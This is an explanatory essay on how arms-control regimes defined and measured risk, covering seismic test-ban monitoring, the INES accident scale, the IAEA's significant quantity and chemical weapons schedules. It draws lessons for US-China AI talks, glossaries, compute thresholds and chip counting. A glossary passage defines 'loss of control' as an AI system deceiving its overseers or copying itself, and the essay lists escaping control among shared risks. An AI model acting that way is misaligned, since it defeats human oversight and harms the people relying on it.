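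Expert meetings continued until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional gatherings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. On 22 July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events. A complete test ban was still twenty years away, and the superpowers had agreed only to cap their underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the group's first session but had joined by the following summer.

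The group's main achievement was a common way of measuring. Its members agreed on two kinds of data:

- Level I was a short list of figures for every signal, such as when the wave arrived, how large it was and what type it was, if the analyst could tell. Stations sent these by telex over the lines that weather services used.
- Level II was the full recording, which other countries could request for events that interested them.

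They then practised, mostly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and reveal no military secrets. The first worldwide trial, in 1984, used Level I data. That year all members endorsed the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament of the Ad Hoc Group*. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and a second trial in 1991 included it. Experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the results. A third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and tested a single central data centre.

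When states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they based its seismic network largely on the group's work. They modelled the treaty's other three networks, which detect sound in the air and in the sea and sample the air for radioactive particles, on the seismic one. The group had advantages that other expert bodies lack. Governments gave it long mandates and let it choose its own leaders, and national institutes paid for much of the work.

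### A scale for accidents

The IAEA and the OECD developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to describe accidents to the public in consistent terms. Of its seven levels, 1 to 3 cover incidents and 4 to 7 cover accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, according to *Fukushima Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, a report by the nuclear news agency NucNet.

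The country where an accident happens assigns the rating, and Japan revised its rating several times after the tsunami of 11 March 2011. Albright and Walrond, in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, record that the authorities first announced level 4, then rated the reactors separately, most of them at level 5. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counts eight separate early ratings for the damaged plant and its neighbour. Albright and Walrond objected to the separate ratings because people near the plant faced one collective hazard, whichever building the radioactivity came from.

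Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, reported that the Japanese regulator provisionally raised the rating from 5 to 7, the top of the scale, on 12 April. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, so the new rating meant an accident about a hundred times as severe, although the plant had not suddenly got worse. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on how much radiation had escaped. The regulator had also changed what it was rating, and the magazine Nuclear Engineering International noted that the new figure covered reactors 1, 2 and 3 as a group.

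Fukushima was rated level 7, the same as Chernobyl, although it had released about a tenth as much radioactive material by then. A tenfold difference would normally put two accidents one level apart, but level 7 is the highest on the scale. In August 2013, the authorities also revised the rating of a leak of radioactive water at the plant from level 1 to level 3, according to *Fukushima Leak's 'Level 3' Rating* (Kiger, 2013).

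Everyone involved was using the same seven levels, but they still had to decide what counted as one event and how soon to assign a level when measurements were incomplete. A scale for AI incidents would need rules on both. For example, if criminals used one model to defraud ten thousand people, regulators could record ten thousand small incidents or one large one.

### Whether shared terms brought agreement

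There is good evidence that political will came first. The IAEA wrote its glossary for agreements that states had already signed. Richards and Zavales found in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that all the most important technical issues for the test ban had become apparent by 1963, but governments took another 33 years to conclude the treaty. Seismologists had defined Level II data by 1978 but first exchanged it in a worldwide trial in 1991, after the Soviet government had come to accept the idea.

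The P5's dictionary also did not keep the five states cooperating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, blames New START's end on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up, neither of which a better dictionary would have resolved.

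The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty matched what experts had agreed five years earlier. It banned tests where they were confident of detecting violations and left out underground tests, on which they disagreed. The match may be partly a coincidence, because public fear of fallout also gave governments a reason to stop open-air tests first. The work of the Group of Scientific Experts is stronger evidence that technical agreement helps. When governments finally wanted a complete ban, scientists from rival countries had already tested a design for its seismic network together.

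Accounts of the origin of the P5's glossary differ. The National Academies trace it to the scientists' 2008 glossary, which would mean that shared vocabulary led governments to cooperate. P5 officials trace it to American-Soviet treaty talks, in which case cooperation came first. Both may have contributed.

Common terms seem to speed up an agreement that governments already want, and they help most when people have to use them. Governments can publish the same definition of a detonator without learning anything about each other, but seismologists who disagreed about the size of an earthquake could compare their readings and find the cause.

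### American and Chinese words for AI risk

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security. The dialogue is unofficial, so the experts who take part do not speak for their governments. A speaker at Brookings (2025) recalled that the participants noticed early on that they had no shared definitions, which made it hard to understand each other's views precisely.

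The two teams chose not to write joint definitions. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they did not want to settle for the lowest common denominator, so each side writes its own definitions and compares them with the other's. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", in Munich in February 2024. That August they published separate lists of definitions, the American one in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and the Chinese one in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 terms about risk a year after the first Munich session, and that each side defined nine of them.

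This method has an advantage over the P5's because it keeps differences visible, as the entries on "loss of control" show. The American experts define it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writers had no established definition of the term for AI, and proposes that control is lost if a system does not follow the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The two sides nearly agree on this part of the definition.

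But the Chinese entry also includes "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase refers to the risk that terrorists might learn from a model how to make such weapons. It comes from the second version of China's official AI safety framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found to discuss catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. Americans would usually call this misuse, because the model is doing what its user wants. If the two governments promised to warn each other about any loss of control, Chinese officials might expect a warning about a terrorist plot that American officials did not think the promise covered.

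The American experts also set numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk". An event qualifies if it would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a country's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. The number of people needed to meet the first threshold depends on the country's population. Permanent harm to 70 million people would meet it in the United States, which has about 340 million inhabitants, but not in China, which has about 1.4 billion.

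### Two international reports on the science

Two scientific reports offer a broader common language. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. An advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft. The report lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated panel members, though many Americans helped to write it. The writers had full control of the text and made no policy recommendations.

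The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of its own in 2025. Its 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the other report, leads the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, calls AI a "moving target" because the meaning of the term has shifted over time. It defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act by itself towards a goal, using the tools available to it.

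The panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded risk limits. However, the developers still define those limits themselves, with no standard tests or outside verification. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promised a full report in 2027.

Diplomats can use both reports to learn what scientists agree on. But the experts summarise other people's research and, unlike the seismologists, do not run the same tests in several countries to see whether the results match. Governments could arrange such tests without exposing their most sensitive systems. Anybody can download an open-weight model, so American and Chinese laboratories could test the same one for the same dangerous skill, much as the seismologists practised on earthquakes.

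### The official talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new official dialogue (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*).

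Two experts from the unofficial dialogue published proposals for both governments shortly before the next summit. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He feared that the two countries would otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The American glossary already has a definition, which requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, to know enough to be sure that the action is lawful, and to have a tested weapon and proper training. By mid-September neither government had publicly endorsed the experts' proposals.

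Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, and their governments published separate accounts. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares them. The American version announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next session due by November, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese version referred to a continuing dialogue on AI and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so the American channel, read literally, might not cover an accident with an ordinary model. Lonergan sees the measures as a way to build confidence, and points out that they include no means of verification or enforcement.

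The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China repeated in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a guardrail is a ban, a duty to report or a general aim.

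The United States and China agree more on which AI dangers to worry about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, finds four dangers that recur in policies around the world: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that escape control. It also finds that a Chinese framework and a draft bill in the US Congress both use training computation to identify the most powerful models, with roughly similar thresholds. But each side tends to describe the dangers in terms that suit it. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models puts Silicon Valley's companies at the centre, while China describes AI safety as a "global public good".

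| Term | What the United States and China share | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | People must decide whether to use them | How far AI may shape the advice they receive |
| Meaningful human control | A general wish to keep people in charge of weapons | How much a machine may do by itself |
| Loss of control | Experts on both sides include systems that people cannot oversee | Whether it also covers terrorists who learn from a model |
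| Catastrophic risk | Several of the same dangers | How much harm makes a risk catastrophic |
| Most powerful models | Training computation as a measure | Which capabilities should also count |
| The subject of the talks | A dialogue and concern about misuse | Whether to call it AI or "super intelligence" |
| Joint guardrails | By Trump's account, that some are needed | What they are |

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The G20 is a promising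 place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, whereas China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul. But "human oversight" would raise Jiang's question again with twenty parties instead of two, and governments could not compare the incidents they disclosed until they agreed on what counts as an incident.

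## Turning treaty words into a number: the IAEA's significant quantity

Governments can agree on a term that is too vague for inspectors to use. The IAEA's 1972 model inspection agreement for NPT members aims for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons. This wording doesn't specify how much material is significant or how soon is timely, and inspectors need to know both to plan an inspection.

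A shopkeeper who wants to detect serious theft by staff fairly quickly has the same problem. She must decide how large a theft counts as serious, how often to count the till, how sure she wants to be of catching a thief, and how often she is willing to accuse an honest cashier because she miscounted.

The IAEA took the problem to outside consultants, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). The group spent several years on it, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper by a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. It picked out four terms that needed numbers:

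- the significant quantity, which is the amount of material whose loss inspectors should be able to notice;
- the detection time, which is the longest that a diversion should go unnoticed;
- the detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors notice it at all;
- the false alarm probability, which is the chance that they wrongly conclude a state has broken its agreement.

In 1977 SAGSI proposed values for all four as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. The IAEA wrote in the early 1980s that choosing such figures required policy considerations as well as physics.

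Inspectors don't have time to measure every item in a store, so they measure a random sample large enough to give a 90 to 95 per cent chance of noticing a diversion and less than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If a sample looks wrong, they investigate before accusing anyone, so false accusations are far rarer than false alarms. These probabilities cover only the accounting. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals, but in the early 1980s it could not satisfactorily calculate how much they raised the chance of detection, so it had no overall detection probability for a typical plant.

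### How much and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium match estimates in a 1967 United Nations report. They include material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose during manufacture, so they are larger than the critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction. The figures are also meant for cases where the suspect is a government, whereas a guard force trying to stop theft by terrorists might treat a much smaller amount of plutonium as significant because it is so toxic.

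The values depend on how directly someone could use the material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "direct-use" materials. Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment is "indirect-use" because a state would first have to enrich it further or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor. The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals that Cochran reported in 2005.

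| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
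| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The uranium figures count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which people often overlook. In *Significant Quantities Rant*, Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012) cite a White House blog post about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States had helped remove from more than ten countries. The post called this enough for 16 bombs, which is 400 divided by 25. But some of the uranium was only about 36 per cent uranium-235. If that was the average, the load contained 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or fewer than six significant quantities.

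The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the state has already built the workshops it needs, practised with substitute materials and finished every other part of the weapon. SAGSI advised the IAEA to aim for a detection time of the same order as the conversion time, which the agency took to mean up to about three times as long.

Cochran thought seven to ten days was a reasonable estimate for turning metal into bomb parts, since American workers had finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb about that fast in 1945. He was puzzled that the IAEA's goal for detecting a diversion was a month. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could have its parts ready about three weeks before the next one. The Office of Technology Assessment had noticed the same gap in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the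 US Congress. It judged that meeting the existing goals at every plant mattered more than setting stricter ones, because the IAEA was already missing some of them.

The goals allow a long time partly because a complete stocktake is disruptive. The operator has to stop the plant, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert everything inside into a form that can be measured accurately. This often takes more than ten days, so a plant that did it every ten days would have no time to produce anything. In the early 1980s most operators would accept one or two stocktakes a year, and inspectors relied on cameras, seals and partial counts in between.

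Shorter detection goals would not remove Cochran's more serious objection. Even if inspectors noticed a diversion at once, a week or a month would be too short for IAEA staff to report to their board, the board to go to the Security Council and diplomats to put pressure on the government concerned. By this standard, detection is timely only if other countries still have time to respond.

The IAEA has since moved away from uniform goals. The 2022 glossary describes a separate inspection plan for each state, with targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The quantities have not changed. But the results have become harder for outsiders to judge. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, found that the agency's implementation report for 2015 gave no information on whether inspectors had met their goals.

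### The 20 per cent boundary

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The most common type of power reactor today uses fuel below 5 per cent, and uranium for weapons is usually above 90 per cent. The line at 20 per cent dates from the 1950s, when the United States began to offer nuclear fuel to other countries, although its exact origin is obscure. The reasoning is that a bomb needs more material as the share of uranium-235 falls, until the device becomes too bulky to be practical. This change is gradual, with no sharp break at 20 per cent.

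The inspectors' response changes suddenly at 20 per cent enrichment. Suppose a store holds 130 kilograms of fresh uranium fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent. It contains 25.7 kilograms of uranium-235, about a third of the 75 kilograms that count as one significant quantity at that enrichment, and the detection goal is one year. At exactly 20 per cent, the same amount of fuel would contain 26 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, and the detection goal would be one month.

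This mattered little while power reactors used fuel far below the line. Many designers of small reactors now want fuel just under it, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) defines HALEU as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. In June 2024 five scientists, including the physicist Richard Garwin, challenged the line in *Science*. They found that HALEU could be used directly to make a nuclear weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024).

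The US nuclear security agency responded in January 2025 that it was finalising plans to ask the National Academies for a study. Its head, Jill Hruby, said the danger depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. The 20 per cent line is based only on enrichment. This makes it easy to apply, but a company can comply with it and still produce a large stock of material that worries weapons experts.

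### What inspectors can measure

At most reactors, inspectors count solid objects. An ordinary fuel assembly, a bundle of rods several metres long, contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium, and one from a research reactor normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect even one missing assembly, so they often work to a much stricter standard than the significant quantity.

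Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases are much harder to check. A wine merchant can count sealed bottles exactly, but a vineyard pumping wine through pipes and tanks all year has to rely on meters, and every meter is slightly wrong. The nuclear version of the vineyard is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to recover the plutonium. Cochran put the uncertainty in its accounts at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through. For a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the planned capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, the calculation goes as follows:

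1. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so 800 tonnes contain about 8 tonnes, or 8,000 kilograms.
2. An uncertainty of 0.5 per cent is 40 kilograms, and one of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms.
3. Divided by 8 kilograms, this is 5 to 10 significant quantities a year.

The plant's accounts could be off by 40 to 80 kilograms of plutonium even if none were missing, so inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether someone had taken enough for several bombs. At a plant a tenth of the size, the same meters would leave an uncertainty of only half to one significant quantity. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore doubted that conventional accounting could reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a plant handling much more than 100 tonnes.

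The IAEA has sometimes relaxed its detection goal to match what its instruments could measure. At a few plants that process low-enriched uranium, it set out to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities instead of one. It argued that a state would still have to enrich the uranium or put it through a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion. That argument doesn't work for a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is already separated.

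The Office of Technology Assessment considered the option of having the IAEA declare that it could not safeguard plants above a certain size. Many experts disagreed. They argued that cameras, seals and checks on a plant's design make it difficult to carry plutonium out of the building, and that a government that owned such a plant might prefer to build a small secret one, buy material on the black market or leave the NPT openly. This is a plausible account of how governments would behave, but inspectors relying on it would be vouching that nobody could easily have removed the plutonium, rather than that they had counted it.

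### The dispute over eight kilograms

In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that the IAEA's figures for direct-use material were about eight times too high, and proposed 1 kilogram for plutonium and 3 kilograms for uranium-235. American designers had known since the early 1950s how to make weapons with far less material than the IAEA's figures, and much of that knowledge had become public. Safeguards also apply to countries as technically advanced as Japan and Germany, so Cochran and Paine thought it wrong to assume that a bomb-maker would be unskilled. They wanted the threshold set well below the minimum needed for a weapon because a state could take a little material from each of several plants.

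The IAEA had considered that last possibility in the early 1980s. It replied that such a scheme would need the help of staff at many plants, and that guarding against it would require more intrusive inspections than governments would accept.

Cochran and Paine used the example of a small fuel factory to show the effect of a lower significant quantity. Each year about 15 kilograms of plutonium get stuck in the factory's sealed machinery, where the operator can measure them only to within about 10 per cent. After five years the machinery holds 75 kilograms, with an uncertainty of 7.5 kilograms. That uncertainty is close to one significant quantity, so the IAEA becomes seriously concerned. If a significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the factory would have to stop and clean out its machinery four years sooner.

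Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, answered in September 1994, after they had published an earlier version. He agreed that the values were based on analyses more than 25 years old. The agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, he wrote, and had not found enough reason to change them after considering the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below 8 kilograms.

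The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, was more candid, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the IAEA had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that "we are in the hands of our member states", which set the estimates. He thought accounting for smaller amounts could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections.

Outside experts disagreed about how far to lower the significant quantity. Garwin wanted the plutonium value cut to 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake" because it wasn't clear that terrorists could build a bomb with so little. His doubt about terrorists carries limited weight here, since the system is meant to watch governments. An executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels suspected that the real aim was to shut down reprocessing,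 and pointed out that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how often to visit, so that nobody can divert that amount between visits. It is neither the minimum for a bomb nor an estimate of what a typical bomb contains. If the IAEA halved the plutonium value to 4 kilograms, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded, which helps to explain why the values have not changed.

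The critics seem right about the physics, since even the agency's spokesman conceded the point, but lowering the values may not be the best way to improve safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that most of the extra inspections would take place at declared sites in the countries with the largest nuclear industries, whereas Iraq had built its weapons programme mainly at sites it hid from inspectors.

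### Training compute, the nearest equivalent for AI

The AI measure that most resembles kilograms of plutonium is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that American measures have used.

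| Measure | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the act provides for fines from August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Issued in October 2023; revoked in January 2025 |
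| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |

In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law similar to California's. All of these are trigger thresholds, and the EU's is only a presumption, much as SAGSI's values were guidelines. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it that seems equally capable.

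These thresholds are easy to forecast. They also separate a few very expensive projects from thousands of small ones, so a university group that trains a modest model has nothing to report.

The main weakness of a computation threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, yet V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on many standard tests. As Cochran and Paine stressed, bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but this took decades, and there is a physical limit to how little a bomb can use.

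The count also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Many recent models give better answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and training compute does not include this. A developer can also give a small model some of a large model's skills with little compute by training it on the large model's answers. Specialised models for biology are often small, which is why the American order had a lower threshold for them. The thresholds can also cover models that need enormous computation but have no dangerous skill.

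Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 corresponds to a known amount of danger. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium may be too high, but it refers to something definite, a single nuclear explosive, so Cochran and Paine could argue that it was wrong. Nobody can show in the same way that 10^25 is too high or too low until AI regulators specify which harm it stands for. The IAEA also sends inspectors to measure the plutonium, while AI regulators rely mostly on developers to report their own compute.

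### Whether AI has anything to count

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the comparison is a mistake. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can find even in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and open-source models spread freely. They conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, and suggest learning from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That point has weakened since 2023, as leading developers have begun to restrict some of their own models because of the dangers.

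*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many raise similar objections and add that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead the research, and that no event has united governments about the danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that AI has anything inspectors could count.

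Other researchers in the review respond by proposing to count advanced AI chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. One study of nuclear arms control concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early.

Inspectors could use a count of chips to estimate roughly how soon a data centre could cross a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a leading chip of 2023 managed in training. A data centre with 25,000 of them would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in 10 million seconds, or just under four months. This period resembles a conversion time, and inspectors who visited every two months would have a chance to notice a training run before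 it crossed the threshold. With chips four times as fast, the same data centre would need only a month.

Supporters of the idea acknowledge that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector could not tell which by counting them. Even so, the contrast between countable plutonium and uncountable software is less sharp than Afina and Lewis suggest. Inspectors cannot fully account for the plutonium at a large reprocessing plant either, and they compensate with cameras, seals and knowledge of how the plant works. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly combine several imperfect checks.

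The objection is much stronger once training is over. A thief who copies the finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, and inspectors counting the developer's chips would find none missing.

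## Sorting chemicals into graded lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Its negotiators wanted inspections that would catch any violation large enough to matter militarily, but they could not agree on how many tonnes that meant. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1990 guide to the talks from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said they probably never would. That amount depends on a country's location, which neighbours it fears and how useful it thinks chemical weapons are. The negotiators instead sorted dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different duties for each.

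Pharmacists treat medicines in a similar way. They keep morphine in a locked cabinet and record every dose. They hand out antibiotics only on prescription, and they leave paracetamol on an open shelf. An overdose of paracetamol can kill, but so many people take it for headaches that locking it up would cause more trouble than it prevented.

### Danger weighed against ordinary use

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for listing toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) in each schedule. The examples below come from *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on trade by Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW officials.

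| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the treaty's purpose | "High risk" | "Significant risk" | "Risk" |
| Civilian use | Little or none | Some, but industry does not make it in large commercial quantities | Industry may make it in large commercial quantities |
| Examples | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Thiodiglycol, for dyeing textiles; DMMP, a flame retardant | Phosgene, for plastics; triethanolamine, for cosmetics and cement |

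The wording of the criteria differs slightly from one schedule to the next. One test for a toxic chemical is whether its properties "would" (Schedule 1), "could" (Schedule 2) or "might" (Schedule 3) enable someone to use it as a weapon. The annex gives no figure for toxicity and no formula for combining the criteria, so governments have to judge each chemical separately.

A chemical's civilian use can outweigh its history as a weapon when it is assigned to a schedule. Armies used both mustard gas and phosgene in the First World War. Mustard gas is on Schedule 1 because it has almost no other use, while phosgene is on Schedule 3 because factories need it to make plastics. UK government guidance (2016) describes the schedules as "roughly based" on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

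The annex also states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify the chemicals to which the treaty's checks apply, but under the general purpose criterion, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on what it is intended for. A textile factory can therefore hold a Schedule 2 chemical lawfully, and an army can break the treaty with an unlisted one. The definition of a toxic chemical in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) mentions the schedules only in a note in brackets.

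Chlorine, which attackers used as a weapon in Syria, is not on any of the schedules. Because it is an element, the rules for unscheduled organic chemicals don't cover it either, so a factory can make thousands of tonnes without declaring them to the OPCW. Industry associations in the United States and Europe condemned its use as a weapon, according to ICCA, the chemical industry's international council. ICCA also credits chlorine with bringing clean water to millions. Scheduling it would have created paperwork for many harmless plants, and the attacks were already illegal.

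### Which amounts set off which duties

All the figures in the table are yearly amounts set by the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the Annex's rules for Schedule 2, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces those for Schedule 1, Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals.

| Chemical | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
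|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 g at one facility | The same amount |
| Schedule 1, for protection against chemical weapons | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes |
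| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes across the site | The same amount |

These are trigger thresholds, but Schedule 1 also has a numerical prohibition. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and it may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Most of a country's production must take place at a single small facility, where the treaty limits the size of the reaction vessels and the OPCW monitors the work with inspectors and instruments.

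Suppose a site makes 150 tonnes a year of one chemical and nothing else that the treaty covers. Its duties depend on the schedule:

- If the chemical is on Schedule 3, the site must declare it, because 150 tonnes is above 30. The company reports its output only as a range, "30 to 200 tonnes". It is below the 200-tonne level, so it gets no routine inspection.
- If it is a Schedule 2 precursor, the site is at fifteen times the inspection level, and inspectors will visit.
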